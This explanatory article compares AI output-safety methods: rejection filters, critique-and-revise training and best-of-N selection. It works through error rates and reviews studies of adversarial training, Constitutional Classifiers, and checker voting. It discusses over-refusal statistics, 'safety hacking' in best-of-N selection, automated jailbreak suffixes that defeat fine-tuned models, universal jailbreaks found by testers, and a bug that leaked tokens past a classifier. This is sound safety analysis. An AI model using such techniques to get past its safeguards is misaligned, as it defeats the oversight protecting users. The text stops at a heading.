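# How AI output filtering approaches compare in guarantees and residual risks

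## What the three approaches are and what a safety floor means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, dangerous medical advice or instructions for a weapon. Developers try to reduce the harm at several stages. In *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) survey measures that range from cleaning the training data, through training the model to match human values, to handling answers the model has already written. They call this final stage the last line of defence.

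Three approaches serve much the same purpose. A hard rejection filter blocks any answer that a second model scores as too harmful. Critique-and-revise training has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trains it on the rewrites. Best-of-N selection generates several answers to one prompt and returns the one with the best score.

### Where each approach acts

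Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, and how much of each it would take to fill a bathroom. The first part is an ordinary safety question, but the second might come from a worried parent or from someone who intends harm. The language model that writes the answer, called the generator, drafts a reply that names the combination to avoid, warns about ventilation, and calculates the quantities.

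A filter acts on this finished draft. A safety classifier is a model that scores an answer for harm from 0 to 1, and the system rejects the answer if its score reaches a set threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) studies a typical arrangement in which Llama Guard 2 is the classifier and a standard refusal replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or higher. If the draft about cleaners scores 0.62, the user sees the refusal and loses the useful warning along with the quantities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a written list of harmless and harmful categories. It uses the list to generate synthetic prompts and answers, then trains classifiers on them to screen both what users send and what the model writes.

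Critique-and-revise training changes the generator's weights before the user types anything. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which is different from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers despite the similar name. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) summarises the steps: write down principles, prompt the model to criticise and revise its own answers accordingly, and use the revisions to train it further. Asked about the cleaners, the trained model would probably include the warning and leave out the quantities from the start. Strictly speaking, this training is not a filter, because no classifier scores the answer against a threshold. It makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't block one that the model still writes.

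Critique can also happen at answer time rather than in training. In an experiment in *SAFETY-J* (2024), an evaluator model criticised Qwen's first answers, and Qwen then revised them without any change to its weights.

A selector chooses one answer from several candidates. It might sample ten answers about the cleaners, with harm scores from 0.08 to 0.71, and release the one at 0.08. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses this safest-of-ten rule as a baseline. The rule always releases something, so if all ten answers are bad, the user gets the least bad one. It also tends to favour the blandest candidate, since few answers score lower on harm than a curt "I can't help with that".

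Constrained best-of-N deals with both problems by adding a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people or AI judges prefer. The system draws N answers, discards those the safety classifier rejects, and releases the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If the classifier rejects all N, the system abstains, meaning it releases no answer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this procedure in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In the cleaners example, the system could now release the full explanation of the hazard at 0.35 instead of the curt refusal at 0.08.

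### The four outcomes of a safety check

Any check that passes or rejects answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, give usable counts. They told a customer-service chatbot a secret access key, forbade it to reveal the key, and sent it an attack prompt that they knew sometimes worked. Six copies of a language model then checked each answer. If at least four approved, the system released the answer, and otherwise it generated a new one. The run ended after 1,000 acceptances, by which time the chatbot had written 1,137 answers. Scaled down to 1,000 written answers, the outcomes look like this:

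| | Check passes the answer | Check rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 851 (correct release) | 1 (false rejection) |
| Answer is unsafe | 28 (false acceptance) | 120 (correct rejection) |

Users see only the answers in the left-hand column. Of these 879 answers, 28 are unsafe, so the residual unsafe rate (the share of released answers that are unsafe) is 3.2%. A stricter rule, such as requiring five approvals out of six, would move answers from left to right in both rows, reducing false acceptances but increasing false rejections.

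Researchers use the more familiar term "false positive" in opposite senses, so it is best avoided here. Wachi and colleagues use it to mean an unsafe answer that gets through, while Ball and Haupt use it to mean an unnecessary refusal.

The judge is the person or model that decides which row an answer belongs in, and a safety test treats its verdict as the truth. Judging is fairly easy in the access-key experiment, since an answer either discloses something about the key or does not, but reasonable people will disagree about the cleaners. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an "oracle", which may be a larger language model fine-tuned for the task or a group of human moderators. Ball and Haupt use GPT-4.1. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) uses a keyword rule. None of these is the true criterion, and a judge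 that misses the same problems as the classifier will count false acceptances as correct releases.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Papers in this area use "safe", "certified" and "guaranteed" for claims of very different strength.

A hard rejection filter guarantees that the classifier scored every released answer below the threshold. This holds by construction for any prompt, including an attacker's, as long as no answer can bypass the check. The filter guarantees that released answers are safe only if the classifier never passes an unsafe one. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a generator's internal states towards a region learned as safe, calls such a perfect classifier unrealistic because safety data are finite and the space of possible outputs is enormous.

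Even the modest version of the claim no longer holds if the classifier only advises. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a classifier gives the generator a verdict and an explanation. If the system forces a refusal whenever the verdict is "harmful", it matches a hard gate exactly. Without that constraint, the proof allows additional risk, up to a limit that depends on how often the generator fails to comply.

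*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a more ambitious theorem about individual answers. It assumes a function that assigns a safety cost to each piece of an answer as the generator writes it, and it sets a total budget. If the resulting problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy keeps answers within the budget with probability one. The paper's working system approximates such a policy by searching over partial answers. Measured by the same cost model that the system uses, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget when the generator was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. A plain filter using that cost model could also have reached 100% on Alpaca by withholding every answer that went over budget, which is a good reason not to read these percentages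 as a measure of harm. The paper leaves jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to defeat a model's safeguards, to later work.

A guarantee about average risk can be more useful than a stricter one about each answer. The selector in *Safety Game* (2025) caps the expected risk of a weighted mixture of candidate answers, so it can include a borderline candidate if the others are safe enough. On 440 benchmark prompts, the selector gave a safe response on 419. With the same classifier scores, applying the best fixed threshold and then choosing the most helpful remaining candidate gave a safe response on 338. The cap applies only to the mixture, so an individual answer can exceed it.

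To certify an average, Kang and colleagues run the system on a calibration sample of prompts, score every answer, and add a margin for sampling error. Their risk score for an answer is

R = 1 − (the probability the guardrail model assigns to "safe"),

where the guardrail model is an off-the-shelf safety classifier. If the average score on 500 prompts is 0.05, one of their two formulas puts the true average below about 0.078 with 95% confidence. They print the theorem as though it covered the risk of a single output, but the proof rests on inequalities that bound a mean, so one answer can still be as bad as the scale allows.

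This bound limits real harm only if two assumptions hold. Future prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, which fails when an attacker adapts to the system. The guardrail's scores must also match real harm on average. When Kang and colleagues set a target risk of 0.10, every configuration they tested stayed below it, but their test also used a guardrail model to score risk. The second assumption is easier to fix. The derivation only needs a score between 0 and 1, so a developer could replace the guardrail's scores on the calibration answers with human verdicts. The bound would then apply to what human judges call unsafe, but the developer would have to pay the judges.

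Some guarantees hold only in the limit of more computation. Watts and Sokol prove that their failure rate falls exponentially with computation if the number of checkers and the required approvals grow together in a suitable ratio. On the access-key task, one of their estimators predicts a tenfold drop each time the added computation equals that of about 13 unchecked answers. The proof requires the answer that checkers approve most often to be safe, because repeated voting eliminates every other answer. If checkers approve a subtle leak of the key 95% of the time and the best honest refusal 90% of the time, more votes make the leak more likely. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can entirely guarantee that the most frequently approved answer is safe when there are so many possible responses.

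Drawing more answers in constrained best-of-N can make it more likely to release an unsafe one. If 1% of the generator's answers to a prompt are unsafe, pass the classifier, and score higher with the reward model than any safe answer that passes, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at least 1 − 0.99^N. Wachi and colleagues put this at roughly 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. They use "safety hacking" to mean selecting an answer that passes the learned check but breaks the true criterion. A claim about safety as N grows is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about which answer is selected.

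For most safety training, including critique-and-revise training, developers can report only an observed reduction in harm, measured on particular prompts by a particular judge before and after training. Ball and Haupt, for example, fine-tune a generator so that its answers fall well clear of the filter's threshold. They report that the mean harmfulness of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as scored by GPT-4.1, fell from 0.19 to 0.04. How much such a comparison proves depends on what else changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two styles of safety training on OpenAI's models, both in a controlled pair that differ only in that training and in the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The released models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so only the controlled pair can tie a difference to the training method.

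Treating an observed improvement as true safety assumes that the judge was right and that real use, including attacks, resembles the test. A random sample from a stated population of prompts would allow a bound on the average for that population, but benchmark prompts are seldom a random sample of what users will send. There is hardly a stable population of attackers to sample from. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

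### Safety floors and secondary risks

A safety floor is a requirement that somebody sets for the minimum safety a system must show. To be usable, it should be stated as a maximum rate of unsafe output, such as "at most 1% of released answers to this set of prompts may be harmful, under this written policy, according to this judge." The term has no standard definition. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* uses the similar term "harm floor" differently, to mean the rate of harmful output that remains after filtering.

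A claim that two systems meet the same floor is meaningful only if it specifies the harm definition, the prompts and the judge. Even the definition is unsettled, as Deng and colleagues noted in 2023 that the field had reached no consensus on what "harmful" means. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), a screening model called Jev was placed in front of a small Qwen model to inspect prompts rather than answers, and the share of harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. This figure cannot show that the Jev system is safer than the access-key chatbot, with its 3.2%, because the chatbot's figure is the share of released answers that leak a key under a single attack, while Jev's is the share of 720 prompts, labelled harmful in advance, that received any answer.

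Changing only the method of judging answers can change whether a generator meets a safety floor. If a generator answers a dangerous request with garbled or off-topic text, a keyword rule will probably find nothing harmful. Under the rubric in *AfriGuard* (2026), which concerns African languages, the same answer scores low on safety because it avoided harm only by failing to respond to the request. A weak generator could therefore pass a strict floor under the keyword rule and fail a lenient one under the rubric.

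A system that meets a safety floor can still carry secondary risks, which are harms or drawbacks that the floor does not measure or that the safeguard itself creates. Delay can be a secondary risk. In tests by Kang and colleagues, drawing ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds per prompt, compared with about 7 for their own method. The best-documented secondary risk is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the system could have answered safely. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari screened prompts with Jev, refusals and other non-answers on 250 harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A second configuration, which sent uncertain cases on to a review of the answer, refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts but answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. Both configurations pass a floor that allows the system to answer at most 6% of harmful prompts, but the first turns away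 more than twice as many harmless requests as the second.

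## Setting up a hard rejection filter and stating its guarantee

Most of a hard rejection filter's behaviour is settled before it screens a live answer. Two filters are useful guides because their developers published the details. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, built for a deliberately small problem. A language model continued stories, and the filter had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for the much harder problem of stopping Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

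### From a written definition to a working filter

The developer first defines the harm precisely enough that two strangers would usually label the same answer the same way. Redwood's labellers marked a continuation as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the story was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and begin before the continuation ended. Illness and death counted. Even for this simple harm, the labellers needed a separate document of edge cases.

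Anthropic's definition also lists what the model may say. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. A warning about which cleaners not to mix would count as harmless. Anthropic considers the harmless list essential for limiting over-refusal.

The filter then needs labelled examples, and harmful ones are scarce in ordinary output. In Redwood's random test sample, only 2.4% of continuations were injurious. The researchers therefore searched for stories likely to turn violent, which raised the share in their initial training set to 10%, and repeated injurious examples up to five times during training. They also counted every "unsure" label as injurious. Most training examples were labelled only once, but at least two people labelled every test example, and a third person settled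 disagreements.

Anthropic avoids this shortage by using synthetic data. A model without harmlessness training writes the examples, which are then translated and paraphrased. This makes it quick to retrain the classifier when the policy changes, but the labels depend on how well a model interpreted the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a classifier for prompts, describes generating a harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier cannot do well just by spotting alarming words.

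Training the classifier is fairly routine by comparison. Redwood fine-tuned a small language model of 304 million parameters, trying 25 combinations of settings and keeping the one with the lowest false acceptance rate. Anthropic's output classifier has an added difficulty because users read each answer as the generator writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

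The threshold should be set by measuring its consequences, because a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning across classifiers. To preserve quality, Redwood had human raters compare pairs of continuations. It then chose the lowest, and so strictest, threshold at which it could be confident that raters would prefer the filtered version at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The resulting thresholds were around 0.002, compared with 0.5 in the setup that Ball and Haupt study. In tests of its newer classifiers, Anthropic started from refusals instead, and set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

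Both methods fix the acceptable loss first and take whatever false acceptance rate results. A developer who has to keep unsafe output below a limit must instead choose a threshold that meets the limit and then measure the resulting loss.

The system also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. It can refuse, as Anthropic's classifiers do, or it can check a new draft from the generator. Redwood's system drew up to 100 continuations and returned nothing if the classifier rejected them all. Watts and Sokol's system keeps drafting until an answer passes.

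The developer has to keep checking the error rates after launch, because they hold only for the generator and prompts used to measure them. A log of rejections will quickly show whether the filter has started to block more than before, but it won't include false acceptances, since the classifier passed those answers. To find them, somebody has to judge a sample of released answers, and testers have to keep attacking the system.

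Testers may also find faults outside the classifier. In Anthropic's first system, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged harmful content. This made one tester appear to have defeated the system completely.

### What is certain and what is only estimated

That error broke the only outright guarantee of a hard rejection filter, which is that every released answer scores below the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the software checks every answer, gives the classifier the same text that the user receives, and blocks every answer that is rejected. A developer can verify all this by ordinary testing.

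The guarantee is weaker when the system shows answers as the generator writes them. The user may have read three paragraphs before the score crosses the threshold, and the system cannot take them back. The guarantee is only that the score was still acceptable when the system released each piece of text.

How many released answers are unsafe is a different matter, and the developer can only estimate it. Three rates determine the answer:

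- p is the generator's unsafe rate, the share of its drafts that are unsafe.
- a is the false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe drafts that the classifier passes.
- r is the false rejection rate, the share of safe drafts that the classifier blocks.

Of all drafts, a share pa is unsafe and passes, while a share (1 − p)(1 − r) is safe and passes. The classifier rejects the rest. If the system regenerates until a draft passes, the answer it releases is in effect a random pick from the passing drafts, so

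residual unsafe rate = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 drafts, and a classifier passes a = 1% of the unsafe ones and rejects r = 25% of the safe ones. If p = 2% of the drafts are unsafe, 2 of the 200 unsafe drafts pass, along with 7,350 of the 9,800 safe ones. The residual unsafe rate is 2 in 7,352, or about 0.027%. If p = 50%, then 50 unsafe drafts and 3,750 safe ones pass, and the rate is about 1.3%, nearly 50 times higher with the same classifier. A vendor who quotes a residual unsafe rate for a classifier without naming the generator and the set of prompts has therefore left out the most important information, because they determine p.

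### Why regeneration raises the risk per request

If the system refuses after one rejection instead of trying again, a request leads to an unsafe answer only if the first draft is unsafe and passes the filter, which has probability pa. With p = 50%, that is 0.5% per request, compared with 1.3% under regeneration. With p = 2%, it is 0.02%, compared with 0.027%.

The gap arises because each regenerated draft is another chance for unsafe output to pass the filter. With p = 50%, only 38% of drafts pass, so a request needs 1/0.38, or about 2.6, drafts on average. Each draft carries a 0.5% chance of an unsafe release, so the risk per request is 2.6 × 0.5%, or 1.3%. Allowing at most three drafts lowers that risk to about 1.0%.

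In this example, refusal leaves 62% of requests without an answer. Under either rule, 1.3% of released answers are unsafe, so the two designs score the same if the safety floor counts unsafe answers as a share of released answers, but not if it counts them per request. Whoever writes the floor should specify which measure applies.

The first of Watts and Sokol's two experiments shows this effect. A language model solved an algebra problem, the user insisted on a wrong answer, and the system was supposed to release a reply only if the model's final answer was correct. The model wrote 2,405 drafts to obtain 1,000 released replies, of which 156 were wrong, so regeneration gave a failure rate of 15.6% per request. Refusing after the first rejection would have lowered the rate to about 6.5% (156 in 2,405) but left 58% of requests unanswered.

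Regeneration works worst on prompts for which nearly every draft is unsafe. If p = 100%, the formula gives a residual unsafe rate of 100%, however good the classifier is, because the system keeps drafting until the classifier misses an unsafe draft. With a = 1% and a limit of 100 drafts, the chance of an unsafe release is 63%. Refusing after one rejection lowers it to 1% per request, but a user who sends the same prompt 100 times raises it back to 63%, so a system that refuses also needs to detect repeated rejections from one account.

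The formula can also understate the average risk when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the generator writes unsafe output half the time for 4% of prompts and never for the other 96%. Its overall unsafe rate is 2%, for which the formula again gives 0.027%. The true rate is 4% of 1.3%, or about 0.053%, because the system drafts more often on the hard prompts, which raises their risk. The formula is correct for a single prompt, so for a mixture the developer has to apply it to each kind of prompt and then average the results.

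### A very strict threshold on an easy task

Redwood's study is still a good example of what a strict threshold can achieve. Its generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Ziegler and colleagues tested the filter on 100,033 of these continuations, 2,447 of which labellers had marked as injurious.

The final classifier passed 2 of the 2,447, a false acceptance rate of about 0.08%. It also blocked 24.5% of the harmless continuations, which would be a serious problem on most tasks, but here the generator could write another sentence. In a direct comparison over 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, so quality had hardly suffered.

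With p = 2.4%, the formula gives a residual unsafe rate of about 2.7 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for the distortion described above by giving more weight to prompts on which the classifier rejects many drafts. They estimated a rate of 2.2 in 100,000 for the final classifier and 3.0 in 100,000 for the baseline version. Without the filter, the rate was about a thousand times higher.

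The correction matters in practice because the classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen continuations but 50 to 60% of the drafts the system wrote while regenerating. The second rate was higher because prompts with a high rejection rate accounted for far more than their share of drafts.

These estimates rest on two false acceptances. One more, including one missed through a labelling error, would have raised the false acceptance rate by half. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 test items, which a third person then decided. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they probably missed a few rare failures on heavily weighted prompts, in which case the true rate could be substantially higher.

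The study's main aim was to make the classifier harder to defeat. Contractors looked for injurious passages that the classifier would pass, and the researchers retrained it on those passages, a method known as adversarial training. After three rounds, the average time to find a new failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors with a software aid and from 20 to 44 minutes for those without one. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change, since the baseline classifier had also missed 2 of the 2,447.

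The remaining failures seemed milder, but this comes from one researcher's blind ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the research team attacked the final classifier themselves, they still found passages with direct, unmistakable injuries that it missed.

The filter let through about 2 in 100,000 answers on ordinary stories, but a determined person could beat it in half an hour. Anyone who quotes the first figure as a measure of safety should also quote the second.

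Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the low failure rate to the strict threshold but leave open whether one would suit other tasks. A story can usually continue in many harmless ways, but a question about a medicine's maximum dose may have only one useful answer. If a strict classifier rejects that answer, further drafts won't help.

### Filters in front of deployed models

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers paper (2025) describes two versions of the system. Anthropic used the first, a prototype that refused a great deal, to test resistance to attack. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants were given ten forbidden questions and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's,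 though some extracted harmful information. In a later summary, Anthropic reports that a bug-bounty programme uncovered one universal jailbreak.

The second version of the classifiers was meant to be practical. In automated tests using jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of training, the model refused more than 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

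Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) reduces both drawbacks. Testers had found that some answers look harmless on their own but not alongside the question. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic added a lightweight check before it. In the final system, a probe applies a simple linear formula to internal activations that the generator already computes. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block them.

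The arrangement, known as a cascade, saves money because a false alarm from the probe only triggers some extra computation. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. In any cascade, a harmful answer that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the full system's false acceptance rate cannot be lower than the first stage's. The first stage therefore needs a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all harmful answers, even if most of what it catches is harmless.

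Anthropic's comparison of four designs gives a fairer picture of the progress than the headline figures do:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
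| Probe and classifier (final system) | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is real. If the earlier design added 23.7%, the final system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's 87% figure suggests. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%. When Anthropic rebuilt the earlier design for this comparison, with a threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of WildChat, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the final system refuses about a third less.

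Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some correct refusals.

A "serious failure" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found only one against the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, and no attack succeeded on all eight. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade of classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools.

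These figures support the claim that the newer design uses less compute and took more effort to defeat, but they don't give a residual unsafe rate. The number of failures per 1,000 attack queries depends on how skilled the testers are and how many hopeless attempts they make, and Anthropic does not publish the live-traffic values of p and a that the formula needs.

Comparing false rejection rates across developers is just as risky. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. The first figure is about 80 times Anthropic's 0.05%, but the benchmarks include harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, while most live traffic is far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. HaloGuard's developers also attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks,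 but someone independent should check this.

### Whether more checkers make a filter safer

Another way to reduce false acceptances is to check each answer several times, as in the access-key experiment. Watts and Sokol call this repeated checking with regeneration. If at least k of n checkers must approve, and a single checker approves a particular draft with probability q, the chance that the draft passes is

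P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Putting the average q for unsafe drafts into this formula gives an estimate of a, the average for safe drafts gives 1 − r, and the residual unsafe rate follows as before.

In a sample of 50 drafts from the chatbot with the secret access key, checkers approved safe answers 95.3% of the time and leaks 18.4% of the time. If three approvals out of six are enough, a leak has an 8.0% chance of passing. Requiring four lowers this to 1.3%, and safe answers still pass more than 99% of the time. Since 22% of the drafts were leaks, the predicted residual unsafe rate is 2.2% with three approvals and about 0.35% with four.

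This arithmetic reveals an error in the 2026 paper, which says that the experiments required four approvals out of six but gives a prediction of 2.2% for the access-key task, which fits three. Watts and Sokol's 2024 preprint gives the rule as rejecting a draft if four or more checkers disapproved, so three approvals were enough. The algebra results also fit this rule. Under it, 43% of drafts should pass, compared with 31% under a four-approval rule, and 42% did. The 3.2% failure rate measured on the access-key task therefore almost certainly came from the looser rule, and a stricter one would probably have done better.

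The method needs independent checkers only in a limited sense. Once a draft is fixed, each vote must be a separate random draw, so that one checker's verdict does not influence another's. Six copies of the same model meet this requirement if they run separately and their answers vary from run to run. If every copy always gave the same verdict, six votes would be no more useful than one.

The formula holds even if all the checkers share a weakness. But a shared weakness gives certain unsafe drafts a high q, which can ruin the result, so the proof has to assume that the most-approved answer is safe.

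The experiments show a mild version of the problem. The simpler of Watts and Sokol's two estimators assumes that all leaks are equally easy to detect, and it predicted a 2.2% failure rate when the measured rate was 3.2%. The other estimator uses a separate approval rate for each sampled draft, which accounts for leaks that are unusually likely to pass the filter, and it predicted 4.2%. On the algebra task, the measured rate was 15.6%. The simpler estimator predicted 15.5% and the other predicted 17.2%.

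Close agreement at failure rates of a few per cent is weak evidence about much lower rates. Watts and Sokol calculate that the access-key system could reach one failure in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked answer, or 160 times by the more cautious estimator. Both calculations use the same 50 drafts. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a leak so subtle that every checker approves it. A sample of 50 would almost certainly contain no such draft, yet no number of votes could bring the residual unsafe rate below about one in 8,000. Watts and Sokol advise anyone with a high-stakes application to run their own experiments before deployment.

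### Bounding how many safe answers a filter disturbs

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, interfering with answers that would have been safe anyway. Its method checks each token before the generator commits to it. The method uses a quantity called the value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the generator continues from this point without interference. It blocks any token that would bring the value below a cut-off c, and the generator samples from the remaining tokens with their relative probabilities unchanged.

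If the system knew the true values, it would never finish an unsafe answer. By the last token nothing is left to chance, so the value is either 1 or 0, and the cut-off excludes 0. This tells a developer no more than the fact that a perfect classifier would make a perfect filter. The more interesting result concerns how often the value of a safe answer dips below c along the way, which would cause the system to interfere needlessly. Written with p as the generator's unsafe rate for a prompt, the bound is

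share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × the average of p/(1 − p),

where the average runs over the prompts that produced the safe answers.

A single prompt with p = 2% shows why this holds. Before the generator writes anything, the odds that the answer will be unsafe are 1 to 49. With c = 0.5, the system interferes only if those odds rise past 1 to 1, a 49-fold increase. Among answers that turn out safe, the expected odds after each step equal the current odds, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the odds ever growing 49-fold is at most 1 in 49, so the system interferes with no more than about 2% of the safe answers to this prompt.

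A stricter cut-off of 0.9 raises the limit to about 18%. If half the generator's answers to a prompt are unsafe, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a meaningless limit of 100%.

The true values are unknown, so the working system estimates them with a small network trained on the generator's internal states. The proof does not cover estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c. They run the estimator on a fresh set of prompts and safe answers, then choose c so that the system would disturb at most a chosen share α of the safe answers. The resulting guarantee holds even if the estimator is poor, provided that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts and the labels are correct.

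But the guarantee covers only disturbance. An estimator that has learned nothing about harm could pass the same calibration and block almost no unsafe outputs. In the residual-rate formula, the method controls something like r, and a still has to be measured.

The working system is not a hard rejection filter either, because its answers can contain tokens that failed the check. At each step it draws a limited number of candidate tokens, and if all of them fall below the cut-off, it uses the one with the highest estimated value. If it abstained instead, the hard guarantee would be restored, but the system would refuse more often.

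In one set of tests, Einbinder and colleagues report that the share of answers judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and answers with safety labels. A competing method that uses the same value estimates to steer token choices reached 90.5% and 79.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged these results and also labeled the data used to train the value estimator, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the training and the evaluation.

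These gains came with limits that let the method disturb up to 45% of safe answers in the first test and 85% in the second, and the paper finds that the actual share stays close to the limit. The generator continues a disturbed answer with different words instead of refusing, so the answer may still be helpful. Even so, an 85% limit offers little protection to the safe answers the method is meant to preserve.

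## What a rejection filter misses and what it costs

The formula for the residual unsafe rate combines everything the classifier misses into one number, the false acceptance rate a. The misses have several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. A classifier can have the wrong definition of harm, or too little computing power to recognise it. It can check answers one at a time when they are dangerous only in combination. A classifier that worked well at launch can also receive quite different answers once the developer gives the generator a new source of information. A rejection log soon reveals some of these faults but shows no trace of others.

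### Defining a harm and enforcing the definition

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, split every safeguard into a definition of which outputs are unsafe and the enforcement that keeps those outputs from the user. If the definition omits some harmful outputs, an attacker can aim for those, and even perfect enforcement will let them through.

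To study enforcement by itself, the researchers chose a definition nobody could dispute, calling an output unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, then asked questions that invite it, such as which colour red and blue make. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word every time. An automated search then found strings of text that, when added to the end of a question, made the fine-tuned models write "purple" at least 96.5% of the time. Further training on such strings restored a perfect score, but after a new search against the retrained models, they avoided the word in fewer than 9% of cases. Defences that inspected or rewrote the question did little better once the attack took them into account, and the best of them avoided the word in 37.5% of cases.

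A filter that searches the finished answer for the word "purple" will catch it, however clever the question. This is a strong argument for filtering outputs, because the filter enforces its definition exactly. But the filter is only as good as that definition, and for most harms the definition is a trained classifier, which is far less clear-cut than a single word.

A bad definition of harm can go unnoticed in a safety benchmark. DecodingTrust counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rates it above 0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same scorer and cut-off as an output filter. Measured toxicity fell from between 32% and 92% to zero for all five models, and the models did as well as before on SQuAD, a set of factual reading-comprehension questions. The zero was inevitable because the filter rejected every answer that the benchmark would have counted as toxic. Any toxic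 answer that the scorer missed would pass the filter and go uncounted by the benchmark.

A second classifier did much worse on the same factual questions. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark for attacks on language models, includes a 13-billion-parameter classifier trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on answers to attacks. When Kim and colleagues used it as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to SQuAD questions, and the model's accuracy score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Rejecting the same share at random would have left a score of about 18.5%, so the classifier was no better than chance at keeping correct answers. This may be because it was trained on answers to attacks, which look quite different from ordinary factual answers.

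A developer soon notices when the classifier's definition of harm is too broad, because users complain and the rejection log fills up with harmless answers. When the definition is too narrow, users who get the harmful answers they wanted don't complain, so the developer will find the gap only by having someone judge released answers under a better definition.

### Harm that a filter cannot compute

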